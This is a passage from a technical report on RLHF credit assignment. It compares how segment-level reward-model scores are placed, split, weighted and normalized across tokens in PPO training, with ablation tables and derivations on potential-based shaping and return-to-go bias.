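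In the last row, the segment model gave a single reward at the end of the response, equal to the average of its segment scores. The resulting policy scored 27.15, about the same as the 27.05 for the policy trained with an ordinary response-level model. So the segment model's judgment of whole responses seems to have been no better for training than the ordinary model's, and the gain to 31.05 probably came from the way PPO received the rewards. The comparison is imperfect because the policy in the last row maximized the average of the segment scores, while the main method maximizes their sum.

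### The same segment rewards with different weights

The ablation comes closer to testing placement. Yin and colleagues kept Phi-3-mini and the segment reward model fixed, and compared three ways of assigning a segment's reward. They put it all on the final token, which they call "no interpolation", repeated it on every token, or split it evenly among the tokens.

| Weights | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters | Arena-Hard | Tokens | MT-Bench |
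|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token placement | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 | 39.1 | 675 | 7.45 |
| Repetition | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 | 23.0 | 512 | 7.42 |
| Even split | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the even split scored about five points higher than final-token placement, though the choice of normalizer made a larger difference. Both alternatives to the even split scored below the 27.05 of a plain response-level reward, so on this benchmark segment rewards improved on that baseline only when they were split evenly.

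The other columns don't support such a strong conclusion. Without the length correction, final-token placement and the even split tied on AlpacaEval at 34.53. On Arena-Hard, final-token placement scored 39.1, the highest of any Phi-3-mini policy in the paper, while the even split scored 34.0. Final-token placement's answers were 14% longer than the even split's on Arena-Hard and 18% longer on AlpacaEval.

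Longer answers could explain some of the Arena-Hard lead, but they can't easily explain all of it. The reported win rate has no length correction, and it rises with the number of tokens across the three rows. But in the main experiment, the policy with one reward per sentence won only 32.8% of comparisons with Arena-Hard answers that averaged 671 tokens, almost the same as the 675 from final-token placement. The extra six points from final-token placement must therefore have some other source. Final-token placement may well have produced better answers to difficult queries, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval score doesn't rule that out.

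The evidence for repetition is weaker. It was far behind on Arena-Hard and on raw AlpacaEval, where its answers were 20% shorter than the even split's. Its 0.36-point lead over final-token placement on length-controlled AlpacaEval is too small to mean anything.

These figures come from the January 2025 preprint of a paper that Yin and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year. The preprint gives one score per condition, without repeated training runs or error bars. A raw win rate near 35% has a standard error from sampling alone of about 1.7 points with 805 prompts and about 2.1 points with Arena-Hard's 500 queries. The five-point gaps are larger than that, but PPO scores can also vary with the random seed, and one run per condition isn't enough to measure by how much.

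Yin and colleagues offer an explanation for the response lengths. They found that long responses sampled during training typically had a few segments with very negative rewards, which should discourage the policy from writing at such length. In their account, placing a segment's reward on its final token dilutes these penalties with zeros on the other tokens, repeating the reward on every token amplifies them too much, and splitting it evenly keeps them at a suitable scale because it divides by segment length.

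Repeating a segment's reward on every token multiplies the total by the segment's length, so a reward of −3 on a twenty-token segment adds up to −60. The claim about dilution needs more support. Placing the whole reward on the final token and splitting it evenly across the tokens give a bad segment the same total penalty, so any dilution would have to arise in PPO's advantage estimates.

### Repetition in Text2Grad

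Another experiment seems to contradict the result for repetition. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write a critique of a response and quote the phrases it praises or faults. Each token in a praised phrase gets +1, each token in a faulted phrase gets −1, and all other tokens get 0. They call this uniform weighting, but it is what this report calls repetition, because a nine-token phrase gets a total reward nine times as large as a one-token phrase does.

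They compared it with two uneven schemes on SLF5K, a dataset of 5,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Linear decay gives the first token of a phrase the full reward and lowers it in equal steps to a tenth on the last token. For a phrase of n tokens, the i-th token of a good phrase gets

rᵢ = 1 − 0.9 · (i − 1)/(n − 1)

on the theory that early errors do the most damage, since the rest of the text follows from them. Content-word weighting gives nouns and verbs the full reward and all other words a fifth of it. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its word sequence a summary shares with the human-written one, and BLEU, another measure of overlap.

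| Weights within a phrase | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.291 | 0.094 |
| Linear decay | 0.253 | 0.068 |
| Content-word weighting | 0.237 | 0.059 |

Both uneven schemes did worse than ordinary PPO, which scored 0.262 on ROUGE-L using a response-level reward that doesn't locate the good and poor phrases. The source of the labels made much less difference, and repetition still scored 0.286 when people marked the phrases instead of GPT-4o.

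Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for content-word weighting to part-of-speech tagging errors. They attribute the result for linear decay to noisier advantages, because linear decay concentrates the updates on the first few tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but the two schemes also reduce the total reward, which the experiment did not control for. Suppose the second segment of the twelve-token example were a good phrase. Repetition would give its four tokens a total of 4.0. Linear decay would give them 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 2.2. Content-word weighting would give them a total of 2.4 if two of them were nouns or verbs. Either scheme therefore cuts the reward by about 40 to 45% relative to the KL penalties, as well as redistributing it.

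*ARCA* (2026), which redistributes one advantage over all the tokens of a response, avoids this problem by requiring the weights to add up to 1. The stated purpose is to separate the effect of moving credit from the effect of rescaling it. Wang and colleagues could have applied the same control by dividing the linear-decay rewards by 0.55, which would have given each phrase the same total as under repetition. In Yin and colleagues' ablation, only final-token placement and the even split use weights that add up to 1.

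### Why repetition did well in one experiment and badly in the other

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Yin and colleagues' ablation, repetition did worse than an even split on all three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not test an even split, so they compared repetition only with two schemes that favour certain tokens. An even split might have beaten all three schemes on the Reddit summaries.

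Still, repetition beat response-level PPO by almost 0.03 ROUGE-L in Text2Grad. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Yin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score that each token repeats | Normalized, with no fixed limit | +1 or −1 |
| Share of tokens with a score | All | About 30% |
| Average segment or phrase | About 10 tokens | About 7 tokens (poor), 9 tokens (good) |
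| KL coefficient β | 0.01 | Starts at 0.2, then adapts |
| Measure of success | A judge's preferences | Overlap with human summaries |

The limit on the score matters more than phrase length, since average phrase lengths are similar. In Text2Grad, the lowest possible total reward for a twenty-token phrase is −20. Yin and colleagues reported very negative scores in long responses, and repeating a segment's score on every token multiplies it by the segment's length, with no limit on the total.

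The unscored tokens probably matter too. Wang and colleagues' instructions for annotating the summaries allow at most two good phrases and two poor ones, and the reward model learned from those annotations. A sentence outside the quoted phrases adds nothing to the total, so the reward does little to make the policy write more or less of such text. When every token has a score, each extra token raises or lowers the total.

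Normalization makes this harder to predict. It centres the average segment reward near zero, but repetition gives every token its segment's full reward, so longer segments contribute more to a response's total. If a two-token segment has a reward of +0.5 and a ten-token segment has −0.5, an even split gives a total of 0, while repetition gives 1.0 − 5.0 = −4.0. If long segments tended to score a little below average in Yin and colleagues' experiment, a typical response would have had a negative total under repetition, and the policy could have made that total less negative by writing less. That would be consistent with the short answers, but the paper doesn't report how scores varied with segment length.

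The KL penalty could have played a part as well. Yin and colleagues used the same small β whatever the scale of the rewards. Wang and colleagues' training code raises β when the policy drifts too far from the reference model and lowers it when the policy drifts too little, which offsets some of the inflation from repetition. (It would also offset some of the shrinkage in their two uneven schemes, so the difference in totals may matter less there than the arithmetic suggests.)

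### Learned and uneven splits

Yin and colleagues left the design of a better, uneven split to later work. Their preference data can't determine which split is better, so an uneven split needs another source of information about which tokens mattered. The methods from 2026 differ mainly in which source they use.

After dividing a response's reward among its sentences, *S2T-RLHF* uses a small neural network to weight the tokens in each sentence. The network takes the language model's internal representation of each token as input and outputs a positive number. The token's weight is that number divided by the sum of the numbers for its sentence. Outputs of 1, 2, 6 and 1 for the second segment of the example would give the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 shown in the opening table. The weights in a sentence always add up to 1, so the sentence's total reward doesn't change.

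The argument for such a network is that a preference may hinge on a few decisive words, such as a negation or a number, and an even split dilutes the signal by giving filler words the same share. But *S2T-RLHF* also argues that preferences are noisy and concern whole responses, so dividing them too finely can amplify errors in the reward model. That is a reason to prefer an even split whenever the weights are unreliable, since it adds no errors of its own. *S2T-RLHF* trains the network together with the policy during reinforcement learning, not on preference data, so the network doesn't learn directly from human judgments which word was decisive.

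*SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, uses entropy instead. It computes one advantage for each segment and multiplies it by a weight for each token. The weight is about 1 for a token of average entropy for its segment and larger for a token with higher entropy, because the model could easily have continued differently there. This needs no extra network, but an uncertain choice isn't always important. A choice between two synonyms, for example, can have high entropy and no effect on the quality of the answer.

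With entropy weights, the first token in each segment from Yin and colleagues would usually get the largest weight, because their segments begin at high-entropy tokens and the tokens that follow stay below the cutoff. Linear decay in Text2Grad also favoured the first tokens, and it did worse than repetition. However, Text2Grad's phrases did not begin at high-entropy tokens, and the decayed rewards had a smaller total.

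The most direct evidence about a token's importance comes from the reward model itself. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much a reasoning step's score would change if a token gave way to an uninformative padding token. Testing every token separately would take one run of the reward model per token. They approximate all the changes at once from the gradient of the score:

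Iᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (eᵢ − e₀)

Here eᵢ is the vector that represents token i inside the reward model, e₀ is the vector for the padding token, and gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the estimates for all tokens. Each token's weight wᵢ is the absolute value of Iᵢ divided by the sum of these absolute values over the step.

They don't use these weights to split the reward, however. If the step's reward is R, token i receives

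R + 0.5 · wᵢ · R

so every token gets the full step reward, as in repetition, plus a share of an extra half. With the example's second segment and the same weights as before, the four tokens would get 1.05, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.05. In a 200-token step, a token of average influence would get 1.0025 times the step reward. Wu, Tan and colleagues kept the full reward as a base because the gradient estimates can be noisy, and the base limits the damage from a bad estimate. It equally limits the benefit of a good one.

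Because only the size of a token's influence counts, not its sign, a token that lowered the score of a good step still gets extra reward. They tried a signed version, in which such a token gets less than R, but it did worse. They suggest this is because the positive and negative adjustments within a step don't balance.

They trained with GRPO and added each token's reward directly to its advantage, so each token in a 200-token step receives the step reward about once. Repeating a score across tokens is much safer this way than using it as a reward in PPO, where the repeated rewards also add up in the return-to-go. The first token of that step would then have 200 times the step reward in its return.

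The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven benchmarks from 48.0 to 53.8. The baseline was GRPO with a reward only for the final answer, so the gain reflects both the added step rewards and the token weighting. In long steps, the weights change most tokens' rewards very little, so the step rewards may account for much of the gain.

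## Whether moving reward within a segment changes what is learned

Splitting a segment's reward evenly across its tokens and placing it all on the segment's final token give every response the same total reward, but they led to different policies in Yin and colleagues' ablation. Chance may explain part of the difference, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect one. Although PPO's objective depends only on each response's total reward, its update for a token depends on which rewards come after that token.

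### The best policy depends only on the totals

With γ = 1, the objective is the expected sum of the rewards over responses sampled from the policy:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Suppose a method gives token t a share wₜ of its segment's reward, and the shares add up to 1 within each segment. The task rewards in a response then add up to

Σₜ wₜ · R₍segment of t₎ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · (sum of the shares in segment j) = Σⱼ Rⱼ

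The shares have dropped out. The KL penalties don't depend on the shares either, so J(π) is the same number for every policy π under every such split, and a policy that is best under one split is best under all of them. (With γ below 1 this fails, because a reward shrinks as it moves later.)

Repeating each segment's reward at every token gives a total of Σⱼ nⱼRⱼ instead, where nⱼ is the length of segment j. If every segment had the same length n, this would be n times the original total, which has the same effect as dividing β by n. When lengths vary, repetition can reverse a ranking. For example, if two responses have one segment each, a 4-token response with a reward of +1.0 ranks above a 12-token response with a reward of +0.6 under any split that preserves totals, but repetition gives them totals of 4.0 and 7.2, respectively.

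### When PPO can ignore earlier rewards

The gradient of J tells PPO how to change the probability of each token. In its most basic form it multiplies every token's term by the total reward of the response:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) · (r₁ + … + r_T) ]

PPO uses the return-to-go instead, which leaves out the rewards from before token t. This is legitimate if the text before token t already determines those rewards. An earlier reward r is then a constant when the policy chooses yₜ, and its average contribution is

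r · Σ_y π(y | sₜ) ∇log π(y | sₜ) = r · ∇ Σ_y π(y | sₜ) = r · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Leaving r out changes nothing on average and removes some noise.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an action can't affect past rewards, so there is no point in crediting it with them. They also warn that subtracting something the action does affect will generally bias the gradient estimate. Dropping an earlier reward subtracts it from the total, so it will generally bias the estimate if the action affects that reward.

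An even split runs into exactly this problem. Token 3 in the twelve-token example receives +0.25 because the second segment, once finished, scored +1.0. Token 6 helped to determine that score, so it helped to determine token 3's reward, but token 3's reward is not in token 6's return-to-go. In general, token k of an n-token segment gets credit for only

(n − k + 1) / n

of the segment's reward. The first token gets all of it and the last gets 1/n. That is why token 6 has a return of 0.85 under an even split and 1.6 under final-token placement: the missing 0.75 is on tokens 3, 4 and 5. This conclusion about even splits is a derivation from the general rule, not a result that Mesnard and colleagues or Yin and colleagues state.

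The same reasoning applies to uneven weights. Token k gets credit for the sum of the weights from its own position onward. If the weights add up to 1 and none is negative, only putting all the weight on the final token gives every token full credit.

### How the missing credit can reverse an update

A value function can't restore the credit, just as it can't when a reward is placed one token early, because it subtracts the same amount whichever token the policy picks. Suppose the policy has two equally likely words for token 6. Word A leads to the rewards in the example, while word B makes the second segment worse and the third better, without changing their lengths.

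| Word | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Response total | Return, final-token placement | Return, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| B | +0.2 | +1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.25 |

A is the better choice by 0.2. If the reward is placed on the final token, an exact value function predicts 1.5, so A has an advantage of +0.1 and B has −0.1. If the reward is split evenly, it predicts 1.05, and the advantages become −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. PPO would then make B, the worse word, more likely, even though both methods have the same best policy. More data wouldn't help, because the advantages are wrong on average.

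The missing credit does less harm when a token affects only its own segment. If the segment's length is also fixed, the missing credit only multiplies the signal for the kth of n tokens by (n − k + 1)/n, so the policy learns more slowly at late tokens but still in the right direction. The KL penalty complicates even this case because it stays at full strength while the reward for late tokens shrinks.

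Segment length usually isn't fixed, which creates another distortion. Suppose the policy can end a segment at its fourth token or extend it to eight, and the segment reward is +1.0 either way. The fourth token's share of the credit is 0.25 if the segment ends there and 0.625 (5/8) if it continues, so the update favours the longer segment. If the reward is −1.0, the update favours stopping.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) needed a condition that rules out this kind of problem. Its method gives an agent extra rewards for exploring as it earns them, then subtracts their sum at the last step, so with γ = 1 the extra rewards in an episode total zero. The proof that this preserves the best policy still assumes that no extra reward depends on later actions. The paper also describes the failure of an older method, which kept an agent's first action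 optimal but not necessarily later ones. Similarly, an even split gives the first token of a segment full credit, and the problem starts with the second token.

Placing the reward on a segment's final token avoids the problem only if the segment's score doesn't depend on any later text. Yin and colleagues' reward model meets this condition, but Wu and colleagues' models take the whole response as input, so a later sentence could change an earlier segment's score without getting any credit or blame. The effect is probably small if a segment's score depends mostly on the segment itself.

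### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added intermediate rewards to help agents learn, a practice known as reward shaping. It can go wrong. Forbes and colleagues describe a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one form of extra reward is safe:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

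Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to a state. An agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that reward if it returns, so it gains no extra reward by going in circles.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards from state s to the end of the episode add up to Φ(end) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, but Φ(end) might differ because the agent's actions affect where it ends up. In episodes of finite length, the potential must therefore be zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also notes. The expected return after every action then falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Schulman and colleagues make the stronger point in their GAE paper that shaping leaves the advantage unchanged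 for any policy, not just the best one.

Score differences on boundary tokens are an example of this. The response-level reward of 1.1 starts on token 12, and the potential is the score at the most recent segment boundary. The potential is 0 at the start, −0.5 after token 2, 0.5 after token 6, and 0 once the response ends. Shaping adds −0.5 at token 2, +1.0 at token 6 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 at token 12. The rewards on those three tokens become −0.5, +1.0 and +0.6, the same as under final-token placement.

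No potential can produce an even split in the same way. After token 4, the potential would have to equal the rewards given so far, −0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. If the second segment scored −1.0 instead of +1.0, the potential would have to equal −0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −1.0. The text up to token 4 is identical in both cases, so a potential that is a function of that text can't have both values.

### Redistribution by attention

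Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) claim in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their way of dividing a response-level reward among tokens is potential-based shaping. They use the attention weights of a transformer reward model, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. They average the last layer's weights over its attention heads and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. Token t then receives αₜR, where αₜ is its weight and R is the response's score.

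Their proof uses the potential

Φ(s) = R · (α₁ + … + αₜ)

where t is the last token written so far. But R is the score of the finished response, and the weights come from the reward model's pass over the finished response. Two responses that share their first five tokens can have different potentials after token 5, just as with an even split.

Chan and colleagues partly anticipate this by defining R as the score of the response that the policy would go on to write from s. If the policy always picks its most probable token, s determines that response, but PPO samples its tokens. The proof also needs R to stay the same from one state to the next, which fails whenever a token changes how the response turns out. Averaging over possible continuations would give a function of the text so far, but the differences in its value between successive states wouldn't equal the rewards αₜR that the method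 assigns.

The conclusion about the best policy still holds because, in practice, Chan and colleagues mix the redistributed reward with the ordinary one in proportions that keep the total at R, which leaves the objective unchanged. They exclude the case with no ordinary reward left from their guarantee, but the same reasoning covers it because the total is still R.

Moving reward within a segment does change the gradient estimate, because a token's return includes only the reward at or after its position. If the first six tokens of a response hold 70% of the attention, token 7 gets credit for 30% of the score, even if it was the word that made the answer correct.

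In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) also use an argument about totals to justify a change to the gradient. They split a model's reasoning into segments, estimate how much closer each one brings the model to a known solution, and use these estimates to weight each token's gradient. Citing earlier work on reward redistribution, they argue that the best policy stays the same if the weights add up to 1 over each response. But that work concerns rewards that add up to the same return, not weights that multiply gradients. Giving every token in every response the same constant weight fails their criterion, yet it only rescales the gradient and leaves the best policy unchanged. Dividing by the response's length meets the criterion but changes the best policy, because tokens in long responses get less influence than those in short ones. The method still beat GRPO on four of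 five benchmarks, for example by 0.908 to 0.850 on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, so a biased weighting can be useful.

### Differences between prefix scores

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim of invariance, and this one is correct. The method runs an ordinary response-level reward model over the response and reads its output at every token. Each token's reward is the change in score when that token is added, so the rewards again sum to the response's score minus a constant for each prompt.

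The potential here is the reward model's score for the text so far, so it meets the condition that attention weights fail. Li and colleagues' formula for the rewards uses only two prefixes, one a token longer than the other, although they describe the rewards as depending on the complete sequence. They prove in their appendix that each token's advantage is the same as with the response-level reward.

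That guarantee holds for any potential, including a meaningless one. An ordinary reward model's intermediate outputs can be poor measures of quality, as in Huang and colleagues' example. Differences between such outputs still preserve the advantages, so the proof is not evidence that these differences measure what each token contributed.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on question answering, starting from LLaMA-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The figures are average scores from the reward model.

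| Starting model | Before PPO | Response-level reward | Attention weights | Prefix differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |

These results suggest that attention weights don't capture what the reward model rewards. The bias from using the finished response could also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Prefix differences and the response-level reward have the same objective, so prefix differences must do better because of how PPO learns, for instance because its value function is imperfect.

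In another experiment, they added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. The method still beat the response-level reward. Because the noise cancels at the end, a token's return changes only by the noise on earlier tokens. That noise averages zero whatever token the policy picks, so it makes the updates less precise without biasing them. The result doesn't carry over to an even split, where the misplaced reward depends on the token the policy picks.

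### Shaped rewards in paired conversations

A potential can depend on more than the text so far, as long as later tokens can't affect it. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a potential in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to agree on plans with a partner. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether a colleague can attend a meeting, and no plan is right in both. After each of the model's turns, the training code prompts the model outside the conversation for the plan it would record at that point, and a program checks the plan against both versions.

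The potential is 0.25 if the plan fits its own version. Once the private fact is available in both conversations, the potential rises by a further 0.10 if the plan from the other conversation would not fit, and falls by 0.10 if only the other plan would fit. It is zero at the start and end. Kang and colleagues put each change in potential on the last token of the turn, in addition to the final outcome reward. In their three-turn example, potentials of 0.25 and 0.35 after the first two turns change the rewards from 0, 0, 1 to 0.25, 0.10, 0.65.

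This goes beyond Ng, Harada and Russell's definition because the other conversation isn't part of the text so far. It still adds no bias, because the training code samples the two conversations separately and nothing the model writes later in one can change a potential from an earlier turn. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves the general rule that subtracting a quantity independent of an agent's sampled actions doesn't change the agent's expected gradient. A small bias is possible because the language model that marks when the partner disclosed the private fact reads the recorded dialogue, so later turns could affect which turn it marks.

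The trained model produced a valid plan supported by the conversation in 28.3% of 240 test tasks. Ordinary PPO did so in 25.0%, or eight fewer tasks. Kang and colleagues also tried shuffling the credit among turns, which can move a reward to a turn before the one that earned it. This produced such a plan in 26.3% of tasks, five fewer than the first model. Each condition had a single training run, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

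### What the bias can buy

An even split may still be useful despite its bias. GAE with λ below 1 also accepts some bias to make advantages less noisy, and PPO may learn better from a slightly biased gradient if its estimate is much less noisy.

In a direct comparison, Chan and colleagues tested their attention method and a version called Uniform, which spreads the response-level reward evenly over all the tokens. Uniform treats the whole response as one segment, so the last of 100 tokens gets credit for only 1% of the score. Within each task, all methods used the same total reward, target for the KL penalty and PPO settings. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

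| Task | All on the last token | Even split | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The even split did worse on the reviews, tied on the summaries and did clearly better on dialogue. Chan and colleagues then varied the required length of the reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews grew longer, training with the whole reward on the last token became unstable and often lost a good policy. Training with either the even split or attention weights stayed stable. The researchers hadn't searched extensively for settings, so better ones might have stabilized last-token training.

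On dialogue, attention weights also greatly reduced the value function's prediction error, which suggests the benefit comes through the value function. This is consistent with the mathematics, because with exact values and λ = 1, an even split only removes credit from later tokens, so any gain must come from the approximate parts of PPO.

Yin and colleagues' segments averaged about ten tokens, shorter than any of Chan and colleagues' reviews. At that length, placing the reward on the final token leaves much smaller gaps between rewards, so an even split has less instability to reduce. The bias from an even split shrinks much less, since the last token of a ten-token segment still loses 90% of the credit for the segment.

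## Normalizing segment rewards by position in the response

The worked examples so far use normalized segment rewards of −0.5, +1.0 and +0.6. A reward model's raw outputs have an arbitrary zero and scale, so the code has to set both before it assigns rewards to tokens. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, this choice changed the length-controlled AlpacaEval score about twice as much as the choice between placing the reward on the final token and splitting it evenly.

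For response-level rewards, most open-source implementations use

R ← (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores on a calibration set, a fixed collection of complete responses. With μ = 3 and σ = 2, a raw score of 4 becomes 0.5. Neither number has much effect on what the policy learns. Each response gets exactly one reward, so subtracting μ lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. Dividing by σ changes only the size of the reward relative to the KL penalties, and a different β would do the same.

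Ivison and colleagues skipped this step. They note that reward models trained in different ways can have very different output ranges, but they found PPO "quite robust" to the variation. They did standardize the advantages within each batch, which removes most of the effect of scale. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that PPO training followed consistent patterns with and without reward scaling, although it recommends limiting extreme rewards for stability. The zero point still matters if the code also uses a fixed penalty. For example, Ivison and colleagues' −10 penalty for a truncated response is severe if ordinary responses score around 0 but mild if they score around −8.

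### One mean for every segment

The simplest way to extend normalization to segments is to use the mean and standard deviation of all segment rewards in the calibration set. Yin and colleagues tried this and got a poor policy. In the responses, they found that the first segments were typically greetings and similar phrases, which carry little information and tend to score low. Subtracting the overall mean makes these rewards clearly negative, though an ordinary greeting should score about 0. The researchers argue that this discourages phrases that a polite answer needs and produces an "impolite LM". More generally, the mean and spread of segment rewards vary with the segment's position in the response.

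Segments that score high wherever they appear cause the opposite problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward for each step. In one of their examples, three planning steps score well, while several of the six solution steps that follow contain errors and score badly. Training on the sum of these rewards makes the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

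### Fitting the mean and deviation to position

Yin and colleagues replaced the two constants with two functions of position. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample 60,000 data points from preference-700K, the collection that also supplied the reward model's training data. The data include prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses.
2. Cut each response into segments and score every segment with the reward model.
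3. Record each reward together with the segment's normalized position p = j/m, where j is the segment's index, counted from 1, and m is the number of segments in the response.
4. At each value of p, compute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards.
5. Fit one line to the means and another to the standard deviations, both against log p.
6. During PPO, normalize each segment reward with the fitted values for its position.

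In symbols, steps 5 and 6 are

Mean(p) = w_μ · log p + b_μ
Std(p) = w_σ · log p + b_σ
r ← (r − Mean(p)) / Std(p)

The fit uses Huber regression, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few extreme values can't pull the line far. (The paper's appendix also mentions closed-form solutions for the coefficients. Ordinary least squares has one, but Huber regression needs an iterative solver, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the scikit-learn function that the appendix names.)

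Using log p makes the fitted values change fastest near the start of a response. Moving from p = 0.1 to 0.2 changes them as much as moving from 0.5 to 1. At p = 1 the logarithm is 0, so b_μ and b_σ are the fitted mean and deviation for the last segment.

To illustrate the formula with invented coefficients, let Mean(p) = 1.0 + 0.5 log p and Std(p) = 0.8 + 0.1 log p. The table gives raw rewards that would produce the twelve-token example, and compares the position-aware result with the results from two sets of constants: a global mean of 0.6 and standard deviation of 0.8, and the last segment's mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 0.8.

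| Segment | p | Mean(p) | Std(p) | Raw reward | Global constants | Last-segment constants | Position-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.106 | −0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.557 | +1.20 | +0.70 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.480 | +1.10 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Total | | | | 3.14 | 1.68 | 0.18 | 1.10 |

The reward model's judgment is the same in all four versions, but the totals that PPO would maximize range from 0.18 to 3.14.

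### The comparison of four normalizers

Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with each of these options, keeping the even split and the rest of their main setup.

| Normalizer | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters | Arena-Hard | Tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 24.10 | 2,446 | 29.9 | 625 | 7.25 |
| Global constants | 17.34 | 22.11 | 2,420 | 31.3 | 639 | 7.14 |
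| Last-segment constants | 20.30 | 24.72 | 2,551 | 29.2 | 641 | 7.10 |
| Position-aware | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |

The position-aware normalizer led by almost 11 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Without normalization or with last-segment constants, the policy barely improved on the untrained model's 18.89, and with global constants it fell below that score. All three policies also scored below the untrained model's 7.33 on MT-Bench. In this experiment, segment rewards with a poor normalizer did much worse than an ordinary response-level reward, which reached 27.05 on AlpacaEval.

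The difference is much smaller on Arena-Hard. The position-aware policy scored 34.0, while the global policy and the policy with a response-level reward both scored 31.3. Sampling error alone could explain this gap but not the one on AlpacaEval, though each row is again a single training run.

Models trained with the three simpler normalizers gave answers 7% to 13% longer on AlpacaEval, but the extra length didn't help them win comparisons, even before the length correction. In the placement ablation, by contrast, final-token placement led to longer answers and tied with the even split on raw win rate.

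Normalizing with last-segment constants is nearly the same as using the position-aware formula with both slopes set to zero, so the gap between 20.30 and 31.05 is roughly the effect of the slopes. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the mean's slope from that of the deviation's slope, but a run with Mean(p) and a constant deviation would.

### A constant that PPO pays once per segment

The choice of zero point also decides whether an ordinary extra segment is worth writing. Yin and colleagues' reward model learns from the average of the segment rewards in each response. Adding a constant c to every segment reward changes that average by exactly c:

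(1/m) · Σⱼ (rⱼ + c) = (1/m) · Σⱼ rⱼ + c

The training loss compares the averages of two responses, so c cancels and the loss is the same for every c. PPO maximizes the sum, which does change:

Σⱼ (rⱼ + c) = Σⱼ rⱼ + m · c

Suppose the policy could add a fourth segment with a reward of −0.1 to the twelve-token example. The total would fall from 1.1 to 1.0, so PPO would discourage adding it. A second reward model whose outputs are all 0.3 higher would rank every preference pair the same way as the first. But it would give the new segment +0.2, so PPO would encourage adding it.

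As *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by c times the length of the episode. This is harmless if every episode from a given state has the same length, but if lengths vary, it can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that loses a point per step will hurry to a goal that ends the episode, while one that gains a point per step will avoid the goal. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) likewise notes that shifting every reward by a common offset is safe only in tasks that never end, because it changes the underlying problem in episodic tasks. Language models face the same problem because each response is an episode and the policy decides when to end it.

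One way to fix the zero point is to give the reward model something that must score 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating an episode as continuing forever after it ends, with a reward of 0 at every further step. Training the reward model on sums would also determine the constant c, since the loss would then contain c times the difference in segment counts between the two responses. But c would be fitted to the preference data, so if annotators tended to prefer longer answers for their length, c would reflect that preference and PPO would optimize for it.

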